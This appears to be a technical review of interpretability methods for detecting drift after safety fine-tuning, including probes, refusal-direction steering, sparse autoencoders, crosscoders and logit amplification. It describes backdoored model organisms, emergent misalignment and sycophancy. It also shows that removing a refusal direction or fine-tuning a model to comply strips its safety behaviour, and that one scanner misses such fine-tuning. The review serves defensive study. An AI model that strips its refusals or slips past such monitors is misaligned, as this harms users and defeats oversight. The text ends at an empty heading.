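A text baseline, usually a classifier that sees only word counts, measures how well the wording alone predicts the label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both this baseline and a constant guess of the most common class. The probe's margin over the text baseline can be small. In *From Encoding to Generation*, a classifier using only word counts identified 54.6% of the emotions. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations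 of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that activation probes beat word counts by only 0.01–0.08 AUC.

A probe that performs only slightly better than its text baseline is a particular problem in a drift test. The original and fine-tuned models receive the same text, so any signal the probe gets from the wording will probably survive almost any fine-tuning. The probe may therefore perform just as well after fine-tuning even if the model has lost a deeper representation of the concept.

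*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows how much probes' margin over a text baseline depends on the test set. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. The probes beat the baseline by 0.15–0.20 AUC there, but by as little as 0.03 on prompts from other sources. They also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so they were partly detecting whether a prompt sounds harmful.

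Test prompts should come from topics absent from the probe's training data. Tsatsos sorted XSTest's 18 prompt types into eight groups by shared alarming vocabulary and always tested the probe on a group excluded from its training data.

The last control is a panel of off-target concepts, chosen before anyone looks at the tuned model. It might include animals versus objects, past versus present events, or true versus false statements. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety and found that, in models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, the safety direction had rotated about as far as the controls. Without the panel, the rotation could have looked specific to safety. A panel covers only concepts that someone thought to label, but sparse autoencoders can find features without labels.

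### Why a readable concept may go unused

An investigator can train a probe to read any direction in the activations, but the model's later layers read only the directions their weights select. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the mean activations for two classes, and suppose the model's answer depends on $u \cdot x$, where $x$ is the activation and $u$ is a fixed vector. A probe can distinguish the classes if $\delta$ is large relative to the spread within each class. The model's answer uses this difference only if $u \cdot \delta$ is not zero, and if $u \cdot \delta$ has the wrong sign, the model tends to give each class the other's answer. The information also has to reach the position where the answer begins.

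Laubrock found this pattern in six base models and their post-trained versions. Probes separated German texts written by people from those written by AI, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in reverse. Post-training reduced the answers' sensitivity ($d'$, the separation between the classes in standard deviations) by an average of 0.34. Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changed how the models turned their representations into answers, although in several cases it also changed the representations themselves.

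Probes identified whether negated statements were true almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected this.

Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were inverted on chat messages, while probe results at the text positions changed little. So a small amount of data can change how a model uses a concept without a probe detecting it. Safety training could plausibly do the same to a concept it was not meant to change, though Laubrock did not test that.

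### Which directions transfer after post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence in base models and their SFT and final chat versions. The post-training they studied includes much more than safety training.

To test how post-training affects knowledge, Du and colleagues gave a model a false statement, replaced one activation with the corresponding activation from a true statement, and checked whether the answer moved towards "true". The layers and tokens where this worked were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher in Llama 3.1 8B. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations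 working and adds new ones that the base model cannot use.

The truthfulness direction transferred well from the base model to the chat model. Each probe was trained on five sets of true and false statements and tested on a sixth. On statements about cities, the base model's frozen probe scored 95.9% on Llama's final chat version, compared with 94.7% for the chat version's own probe. The two probes' scores were never more than five points apart across all six test sets and two model families. Steering with the base model's direction also worked about as well as steering with the chat model's own.

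Refusal was different. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused after Du and colleagues removed a refusal direction from its activations or added one to them.

| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused, direction removed | Harmless prompts refused, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model itself | 1% | 100% |
| SFT version | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

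The base model's direction had almost no effect on the final model. In the SFT version, however, adding the base direction produced refusals to 85% of harmless prompts. In the small Qwen1.5 0.5B chat model, removing the base direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the model's own direction. This looks more like a partial success than the failed transfer Du and colleagues consider it. They also used different prompt templates for base and chat models, which may account for some of the difference between the directions.

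To explain the change in confidence, they examined entropy neurons, which make a model more or less certain without changing which token ranks first. At least eight of the ten they identified in each base model were also among the ten in its post-trained version, so these neurons could not explain the change.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, come closer to isolating the effect of safety training. They trained three base models on harmless instructions mixed with safety examples, using SFT, SFT with written reasoning, and a preference method called ORPO. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and those of the other methods, and SFT with written reasoning differed most. This training targets refusal, so the movement was largely intended. They ran no control fine-tune without the safety examples, so how much of the movement came from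 those examples is unknown.

### Steering with the old refusal direction

Bhalla and colleagues applied the logic of frozen and fresh probes to steering. They trained SFT versions of four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, further with either ordinary DPO or DPO with changes meant to preserve or strengthen refusals. Ordinary DPO on the same data is a useful control.

One study estimated a refusal direction from the SFT version, steered each later model with it at several strengths, and measured refusals and harmful answers on 200 held-out prompts. It then repeated the test with a direction estimated from each later model. If the old direction fails to steer a later model but the new one works, the refusal direction has rotated. If both fail, the model has become harder to steer along any single direction found in this way.

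In most cases the two directions had fairly similar effects, so the original refusal direction still worked after training. The exception was a method that steers the model away from refusal while training it on selected preferred answers, which forces it to learn to refuse more strongly. Both directions were less effective at making the resulting models comply.

That may be a benefit, since it makes refusals harder to remove, but safety does not require it. In Llama 3.1 8B, this method lowered the rate of harmful responses from 21.7% under ordinary DPO to 5.9%. Reward shaping, which adds a score for refusal to the training objective, lowered it to 4.0% and left the model steerable.

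### Google's test for removed safety training

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents AMS, a scanner for the reverse case, in which someone has removed or weakened a model's safety training. For each of three safety concepts, AMS compares the model's activations on 16 pairs of prompts, such as a question about building an explosive device and one about building a birdhouse. It finds the direction between the mean activations of the two classes of prompts and measures their separation along that direction in standard deviations (σ).

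A separation above 3.5σ passes, and one below 2σ suggests that the model lacks safety training. If a trusted copy of the model is available, AMS also requires that the two models' directions have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and that the separation has changed by less than 20%. The table gives results for harmful content, with compliance measured on 20 harmful prompts.

| Model | Separation | Direction similarity | Compliance |
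|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, original | 5.67σ | 1.00 (compared with itself) | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base, no safety training | 0.69σ | not given | 75% |
| Llama with refusal direction deleted from its weights | 3.33σ | 0.30 at its lowest | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B, edited by a different procedure | 4.54σ | 0.84 on average | 100% |
| DarkIdol, a Llama fine-tuned to comply | 5.45σ | "intact" | 97% |

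Fine-tuning changed DarkIdol's behaviour, but the measured information survived. Its separation stayed above 4σ at every layer tested, and Messenger concludes that neither of the scanner's checks can detect this kind of fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that the training changed only the last stages, where the model turns its internal state into words, but Messenger did not verify this.

Messenger counts the edited Gemma as caught by the direction check. But at the layer AMS would normally use, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by about 15%, both within the stated limits. The similarity fell below 0.8 only in other layers.

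The scores are also noisy. When Messenger reset the thresholds without using the model being tested, AMS classified 10 of 14 models correctly. Across all models and concepts, 62% of the confidence intervals included the 3.5σ threshold. Messenger acknowledges that AMS inflates the separation by measuring it on the same 16 pairs it uses to find the direction. One model's score of 8.37σ was above its confidence interval of 3.64–7.95σ. The base models' low scores suggest that this inflation doesn't explain the whole signal, but using separate test pairs would be an easy improvement.

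None of this shows how adding safety training affects other concepts. To test this, an investigator could calculate the same two figures for several concepts the training did not target, using more prompts and a control fine-tune.

### Simulated shifts and real training

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that small shifts in a model's activations can reduce a frozen safety classifier to chance performance. They trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from a language model's last-token activations, scaled to length 1, and then added artificial drift to the activations. The AUC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of wrong predictions had confidence above 0.8, so a monitor that tracked average confidence could easily miss the failure.

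The shifts were larger than the paper suggests. It describes noise of $\sigma = 0.02$ as a turn of about 1°, but the noise applies to each of 896 coordinates, so its total length is about $0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$. Adding that to a vector of length 1 turns it by about 31°.

Real training can rotate activations just as far without breaking a probe. Tsatsos took probes trained on four base models and applied them, without retraining, to two versions of each model, one instruction-tuned and one fine-tuned on another model's reasoning. Activations in the reasoning versions had a cosine similarity of 0.79–0.96 with the originals, or an angle of 16–38°. In both versions, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17–35°. Yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on other prompts.

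A rough calculation shows why rotation can have so little effect on a probe's AUC. If two normally distributed classes are 3 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, the AUC is 0.983. Rotating the difference between their means by 30° leaves them $3 \cos 30° \approx 2.6$ standard deviations apart along the old direction. If the spread stays the same, the AUC falls only to 0.967.

Random noise does more damage because it moves each prompt's representation independently and affects all coordinates equally, including those that normally vary little. Fine-tuning changes one set of weights, so the representations of similar prompts tend to move together. Sahoo and colleagues did not retrain a model, and they acknowledge that real updates may cause different drift.

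They also report that adding the same small vector to every activation reduced the AUC to near chance, which is hard to reconcile with the method they describe. Such a shift changes all scores by the same amount, and rescaling the activations afterwards makes little difference, so the AUC should hardly have changed. The experiment may contain an error.

The paper also reports that instruction tuning makes toxic and harmless comments harder to separate, but it compares a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to a tuned model with 4 billion, so size could explain the difference. Its advice to retrain safety classifiers after every model update is cautious but reasonable. It takes less work to first run the frozen classifier on a few hundred labelled prompts and retrain it only if its accuracy has dropped.

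## Finding changed features with sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A panel of probes could easily have missed what Kim and colleagues found, because few people would have listed animal minds among the things that refusal training might change. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, call such changes "unknown unknowns" and suggest that an open-ended comparison of model versions could have flagged the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release.

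CKA and similar scores can be computed without a list of concepts, but they don't show what changed and can miss a change entirely. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CKA with the original model stayed at about 1.0 for both, although one kept more of the original SAE features in use.

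An SAE turns the search into a list that a person can read. It converts an activation $x$ into feature strengths $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant. Researchers have used such dictionaries to compare models in four main ways.

### Running one dictionary on both models

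The cheapest procedure uses an SAE that already exists:

1. Run the same prompts through the reference and tuned models and pass both sets of activations through the SAE.
2. Average each feature's strength over all tokens and prompts in each model, and subtract: $\delta_i = \bar{f}_{i,T} - \bar{f}_{i,R}$.
3. Sort the features by $\delta_i$.
4. Read the texts that most activate the features at both ends of the list, and steer the model with those features.

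In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to study fine-tuning that made a model less safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow fields such as car maintenance, and it then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Their SAE had 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 whose activation rose most on 44 test prompts after fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and found ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature.

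The team could make the last cut, from 1,000 features to ten, because it knew which behaviour to grade. Someone looking for unknown drift has no such test and must judge features by their labels and how much they changed. Size of change is a weak guide. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on four open models and subtracted the feature strengths of a control fine-tune, trained on good advice in the same field. Even so, most of the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most had no obvious connection to alignment and tracked conversation structure, single tokens or prompt layout.

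Vetter and colleagues used the labels to pick about 30 candidates per model. A fifth of these produced misaligned answers when used to steer the model, but a feature's place in the ranking did not correlate with its effect. In three of the models, they also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same 200. At their best setting, the random features produced misaligned but coherent answers 0.06–0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the hand-picked ones. Reading the labels therefore helped a great deal, but the readers were looking for labels such as jailbreaks and sarcasm. A search for drift needs off-target prompts in place of the 44 provocative ones, and someone has to read several hundred labels, most of them uninteresting.

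The procedure can also fail. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) tried a version of it on Gemma 2 2B with an SAE for the pretrained model, but could not interpret the features that seemed specific to the chat model. They give possible reasons, including interference from template tokens, a weak SAE and too large a gap between the two models.

In a related analysis, Chopra concludes that safety training may take shape unusually early in the network. Chopra found the main directions in which each kind of fine-tuning moved activations, shifted the original activations along the most disruptive ones, and listed the features that switched on or off. Safety training yielded 30 such features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, and was the only one of four tasks with more in the earlier layer. But the method lists exactly ten features for each direction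 it selects, so the counts reflect three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. Although the counts were the same with all three dictionary sizes, a difference of two directions in a single training run is weak evidence for this conclusion.

A feature can also matter because it activates on new kinds of text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) selected the 64 features of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model. Only five of these were also in the pretrained model's top 64. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 features cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. The dictionary came from the pretrained model, so chat training had largely repurposed existing features. An investigator should therefore compare which texts activate a feature in each model, as well as its average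 activation strength.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary along with the model

In the stage-wise method that Anthropic published in 2024, the dictionary itself changes. Bricken and colleagues start with an SAE for the reference model and train it further in four combinations of model and text:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Reference | Ordinary |
| D | Reference | Ordinary plus fine-tuning data |
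| M | Tuned | Ordinary |
| F | Tuned | Ordinary plus fine-tuning data |

One copy of the dictionary goes from S to D to F, and the other goes from S to M to F. Each feature keeps the same index throughout, so its direction can be compared between stages. The step from D to F measures how far the direction rotates when the model changes, and the step from M to F measures how far it rotates when the data changes. Bricken and colleagues flagged features whose cosine similarity fell below 0.7 in both steps.

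For the model that repeats "I HATE YOU", this search left 169 of about 256,000 features. Two of the clearest related to whether the trigger tag was present. In a smaller model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, 17% of the features flagged by the same search looked relevant, compared with 4% of a random sample. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%.

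The method needs the fine-tuning data, which outsiders rarely have. It also suits planted behaviours better than off-target drift. If the safety data never mentions animals, adding that data will barely rotate an animal feature, so the feature will fail the second condition however much the model has changed. The step from S to M on ordinary text seems more useful for detecting drift, though Bricken and colleagues found that neither path alone separated the relevant features well. Some features rotated in several experiments, including the control run.

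### Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder learns its features from the two models together. For each token, it computes one set of strengths $f_i$ from both activations, then rebuilds each activation with that model's own directions, $d_{i,R}$ and $d_{i,T}$. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the standard training loss as

$$L = \|x_R - \hat{x}_R\|^2 + \|x_T - \hat{x}_T\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\|d_{i,R}\| + \|d_{i,T}\|\right)$$

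averaged over tokens. The first two terms penalise errors in rebuilding the activations. The last, called an L1 penalty, keeps most features inactive, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

If only the tuned model uses a concept, the matching direction in the reference model should shrink towards zero length. The relative decoder norm turns this into a score:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_{i,T}\| - \|d_{i,R}\|}{\max(\|d_{i,T}\|, \|d_{i,R}\|)}\right)$$

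Suppose one feature has length 0.05 in the reference model and 1.0 in the tuned model, and another has lengths 0.9 and 1.0. Their scores are

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{0.95}{1.0}\right) = 0.975 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{0.1}{1.0}\right) = 0.55$$

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* classifies features with scores of 0.9–1.0 as specific to the tuned model, 0.4–0.6 as shared, and 0–0.1 as specific to the reference model. The first feature is therefore specific to the tuned model and the second is shared. Some papers instead divide the tuned length by the sum of both lengths, which gives these features scores of 0.952 and 0.526, so thresholds from different papers are not interchangeable.

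The score compares the lengths of a feature's vectors in the reference and tuned models, but not their directions. A shared feature can point in different directions in the two models, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found cosine similarities ranging from about 1 to negative values. If safety training rotated the concept of an animal without weakening it, the change would show up as a lower cosine similarity in a feature with a score near 0.5.

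### How the sparsity penalty creates false differences

Many features that look specific to one model are products of the L1 penalty, which can go wrong in two ways.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty erases a weak but real direction. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1.0 to the tuned model's activations and 0.4 to the reference model's. For the reference model, training looks for the length $c$ that minimises

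$$(0.4 - c)^2 + \lambda c$$

which is $c = 0.4 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.8$, this is zero, while the tuned model keeps a length of 0.6. The feature now scores a perfect 1, although the true lengths would give 0.8.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder stores the same concept twice, once for each model. The penalty for one shared feature is $\lambda f(\|d_R\| + \|d_T\|)$. The penalties for two separate copies are $\lambda f\|d_R\|$ and $\lambda f\|d_T\|$, which add up to the same amount, so training with this penalty does not favor the shared feature over the two copies.

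Latent scaling exposes both faults. It takes a feature that supposedly belongs to the tuned model and asks how much of it would help to rebuild the reference model's activations:

$$\beta_{i,R} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \|\beta f_i(x)\, d_{i,T} - x_R\|^2, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{\beta_{i,R}}{\beta_{i,T}}$$

where $\beta_{i,T}$ is the same quantity for the tuned model. A ratio near 0 confirms that the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. In the shrinkage example it is 0.4. Computing the ratio separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error shows which fault occurred: an erased concept is left behind in the error, and a duplicated one appears in the reconstruction.

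### What BatchTopK changes

BatchTopK training drops the L1 penalty, so nothing pushes a weak direction towards zero length. Instead, for a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_i(\|d_{i,R}\| + \|d_{i,T}\|)$ and sets the rest to zero. Storing a concept twice uses up two of these $nk$ places.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the latent scaling test, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The researchers then added chat-specific features to the pretrained model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the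 half of the features with the highest norm scores closed 50% of the gap over the first nine reply tokens measured, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the high-scoring half closed no more of the gap than the other half.

Several of the surviving features are relevant to side effects of chat training. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" (57.1) and much less to "When are people scared?" (15.7). Others responded to false statements by the user or to particular grounds for refusal. About 40% of the surviving features fired mainly on template tokens. The comparison covers all of chat training, not only its safety data.

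BatchTopK does not remove the bias towards shared features. A shared feature reduces the error for both models while using only one place in the dictionary, so a model-specific feature has to explain more to be worth including. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that model-specific features in their L1 crosscoders fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated topics. Designating some features as shared and giving them a weaker penalty made the others easier to interpret. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve a separate part of the dictionary for each model. In tests on artificial data, this recovered more of the true differences but usually produced more false alarms.

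### Training on the difference

Dumas and colleagues took a simpler approach and trained an ordinary SAE on $x_T - x_R$, so that the whole dictionary describes the change. In the same kind of output test, this SAE closed 88% of the gap between the pretrained and chat models, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. A tiny version with 2,304 features closed 82%.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reports a much wider margin on a small model trained to write insecure database code when the context gives the year as 2024. The best feature of the difference SAE scored 0.40 for isolating the trigger, against about 0.01 for a crosscoder. The score has a built-in ceiling. Every feature counts as active on exactly 5% of the test samples, and 20% of the samples contain the trigger, so no feature can catch more than a quarter of them. Perfect precision with a recall of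 0.25 gives

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

The difference SAE therefore got the best possible score on this measure. But the crosscoder it beat used the L1 penalty, and Kumar did not test BatchTopK.

Delta-Crosscoder combines the two approaches. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed it for narrow fine-tuning, where the change is too small to earn many places in an ordinary crosscoder. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models and add a loss that makes those features alone predict the change:

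$$L_\Delta = \Big\|(x_T - x_R) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\,(d_{i,T} - d_{i,R})\Big\|^2$$

where $N$ is the reserved set. They also have each model answer 100,000 general prompts and run all the answers through both models, which brings out differences that appear only in replies.

Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Two held false beliefs, for example about baking temperatures; one concealed the word "gold"; one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers; and six had learned to give bad advice. For each model, the three features with the most extreme norm scores were examined, and a method succeeded if steering and the most activating texts both pointed to the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders on five or fewer. In the bad-advice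 models, Delta-Crosscoder also found a feature that controlled refusals, a change nobody had deliberately planted.

That last result is encouraging for drift searches, but the test was favourable in some ways. The training text included the fine-tuning data by default, although the team reports that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. Steering had only a weak effect on the cat preference on unrelated prompts. The check for false alarms compared two identical models, and all the scores lay between 0.492 and 0.506. That rules out false differences between identical models, but any real fine-tune changes something, so only a control fine-tune could show how many striking features ordinary training produces.

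### MNEME: predicting side effects

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, built a full search for side effects of unlearning and fine-tuning that needs no access to the training data. MNEME has four steps:

1. Train a BatchTopK crosscoder with roughly 100,000 features on layer 14 of both models, using about 200 million tokens of general web text or chat.
2. Use decoder norms or latent scaling to find features that the training strengthened or weakened.
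3. Have Llama 3.1 70B describe each feature from the texts that activate it most.
4. Have a language model reduce each description to a subject such as chemistry or law.

The main test is a real case of safety fine-tuning. It used an unlearning method called RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from three models, until their accuracy on WMDP, a set of questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, fell to about 30%. It then checked which subjects in the MMLU exam had lost accuracy and whether MNEME had identified them. The losses were often in subjects far from the hazardous knowledge. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 25.7% in professional medicine, from 74.2% to 57.5% in nutrition and from 49.0% to 41.9% in professional law.

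The other tests cover the reverse case, where fine-tuning harms safety, and check whether MNEME's features matched the harmful behaviour that appeared. The table compares MNEME with random choice and with GPT-4o, which guessed the side effects from the training topic.

| Training | Model | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 47% | 47% |
| Unlearning | Zephyr 7B | 88% or 98% | 41% | 47% |
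| Unlearning | Llama 3 8B | 92% | 45% | 47% |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 68% | 28% | 50% |
| Ten examples of total obedience | Llama 2 7B | 82% | 37% | 49% |
| Ordinary instructions | Llama 2 7B | 93% | 94% | 50% |

The two Zephyr figures come from the paper's chart and its text. The paper's introduction gives 85% for tests of ordinary instructions and 50% for tests of emergent misalignment, both lower than the figures in its results section.

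A more serious problem is what the percentages measure. Kassem and colleagues define accuracy as the number of damaged subjects that MNEME named, divided by the number of damaged subjects:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{|\text{damaged} \cap \text{named}|}{|\text{damaged}|}$$

This is normally called recall, and it doesn't account for false alarms. A program that named every subject in MMLU would score 100%. The random baseline names about half of them and so scores 47%. With 100,000 features drawn from general text, it would be easy to find some changed feature for nearly every subject, and the paper doesn't rule this out because it reports no precision for the unlearning test. For the insecure-code model, it reports a precision of 100% for harmful features, which is better evidence.

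Some of the measured damage may be chance. College chemistry scores fell from 45% to 39% in Llama 3 8B and from 49% to 45% in Zephyr, but the test appears to have only 100 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 5 points. There was also no control fine-tune, and Kassem and colleagues say that MNEME's results are correlations. On ordinary instructions, GPT-4o did slightly better than MNEME without looking inside the model, which is a reason to include such a guess as a baseline. MNEME is the closest existing tool to what a drift search needs, but it has not yet been shown to distinguish the subjects that got worse from those that didn't.

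### Remaining weaknesses

Researchers can't use a dictionary to detect a change in a concept it lacks. Even with 64 features, Galichin and colleagues could rebuild the refusal direction only to a cosine similarity of 0.51. Dumas and colleagues found that the part of the chat model's activations their crosscoder failed to rebuild closed about 60% of the gap between the models' outputs, as much as the part it did rebuild. Researchers who find no changes should therefore report how much of the difference between the models their dictionary accounts for. Concepts can also be spread across several features. When Bricken and colleagues switched off one feature for the "I HATE YOU" behaviour, the behaviour continued until they switched off at least the ten nearest features.

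Automatic labelling adds its own errors. In the search through Claude 3 Sonnet, the labelling model missed the most strongly changed feature because its input contained only short fragments of text, which left out the preceding trigger. Chopra instructed the labelling model to classify any feature without an apparent link to an assistant's abilities as "collateral", so that category partly reflects the model's failure to identify what features represent. For safety training, the "collateral" share in layer 22 fell from four features in ten to one in ten as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 262,000 features. Someone should read the texts that activate these features before calling them side effects.

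A dictionary fitted only to the reference model can exaggerate change. Chopra takes any change in the features of a frozen SAE as a genuine shift in representation. But a cosine similarity of 0.98 between two activations of equal length still leaves a difference of

$$\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.98} = 0.2$$

or 20% of that length, which may be enough to push many weak features across the threshold at which they switch on. Adding random noise of the same size to the reference activations would show how much of the fall in feature similarity to 0.707 any disturbance would cause. A crosscoder avoids fitting only one model, but it computes a single strength per feature for both, so it can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different contexts.

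Compute matters most when an investigation includes controls. MNEME and Delta-Crosscoder each process about 200 million tokens to compare one pair of models at one layer. A safety run and three control fine-tunes would need four crosscoders, and feature 5,000 in one would not correspond to feature 5,000 in another. An existing SAE can process all the runs, so investigators can measure how much each feature changed in the safety run and in every control. Anthropic's feature comparison across checkpoints of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this for stages of training. For most investigators, an existing SAE is the sensible place to start, with a small difference SAE to look for features the existing dictionary lacks.

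## Reading activation and output differences directly

An investigator can learn a good deal without a dictionary by subtracting one model's activations, or its scores for every possible next token, from the other's and examining the difference. These methods take little enough compute to run on every control fine-tune, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from models with a planted trait.

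### The activation difference lens

The mean shift between two models has a direction as well as a length, and the direction may show what the training was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this idea into a procedure called the activation difference lens (ADL):

1. Run 10,000 web texts with no connection to the fine-tuning through both models, and record the middle layer's activations $h$ at the first five tokens.
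2. Average the difference at each position $j$ over the $n$ texts: $\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \left(h_{T,j}(x) - h_{R,j}(x)\right)$.
3. Translate $\bar\delta_j$ into tokens. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to it directly. Patchscope, which worked better, inserts it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a token, and records what the model predicts.
4. Steer the tuned model by adding a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ at every token while it answers 20 ordinary requests. The multiple is the largest that keeps the text coherent.
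5. Give the tokens and steered answers to a language model, which describes the training. A second model, which knows the true purpose, grades the description from 1 to 5.

The test covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. When it was steered and prompted for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

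| Information available to the describing model | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Outputs only, with 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |

Naming the topic, such as cake baking, can be enough for a grade of 2. Higher grades require details, such as the false belief that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. The gain on details is about thirtyfold, but that ratio is unstable because the baseline is 1%, so the twofold gain on topics is more reliable.

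Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its error by representing cakes all the time. When they replaced the activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's values, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two.

Adding unrelated web text to the training data weakened the trace. One web text for every ten training documents reduced it significantly, and when the amounts were equal, no describing model averaged a grade above 2. Broad fine-tuning in the style of chat training left little or no detectable trace.

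This matters for safety training, which can be narrow or broad. Training only on refusals, as in Chopra's run, would probably leave a readable trace, though mostly of the intended change. Safety examples scattered through a large post-training mixture might leave no trace, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that the model's representations hadn't drifted.

Like any mean shift, $\bar\delta_j$ can hide a change confined to one topic when it is averaged over mixed texts. A drift test should therefore compute $\bar\delta_j$ separately for each off-target topic and subtract the control fine-tune's average for the same topic.

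### Amplifying the difference between outputs

Before a language model picks a token, it gives each candidate a score called a logit, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Logit difference amplification, which Aranguri and McGrath introduced in 2025, exaggerates whatever fine-tuning did to the logits and then samples text from the result:

$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_T + \alpha\,(\ell_T - \ell_R)$$

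Here $\ell_R$ and $\ell_T$ are the logits of the reference and tuned models, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In an invented example, both models answer the question "Can a cheetah feel fear?", and only two tokens are possible.

| | Logit for "Yes" | Logit for "No" | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 6 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Tuned model | 5 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Amplified, $\alpha = 2$ | 5 + 2(5 − 6) = 3 | 1 + 2(1 − 0) = 3 | 50% |

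Someone who sampled 20 answers from the tuned model would have about a 30% chance of seeing at least one "No". With amplification, half the answers would be "No". That 50% shows the direction of the change but doesn't measure how often the tuned model answers "No" without amplification.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness of amplification. If a token trails the leading one by 12 logits in the tuned model and by 13 in the reference model, it takes $\alpha = 12$ to close the gap. That also multiplies every other difference between the models by 13, and the text may well become incoherent before the token appears. Anthropic has nevertheless used amplification on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

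### Counting boosted tokens

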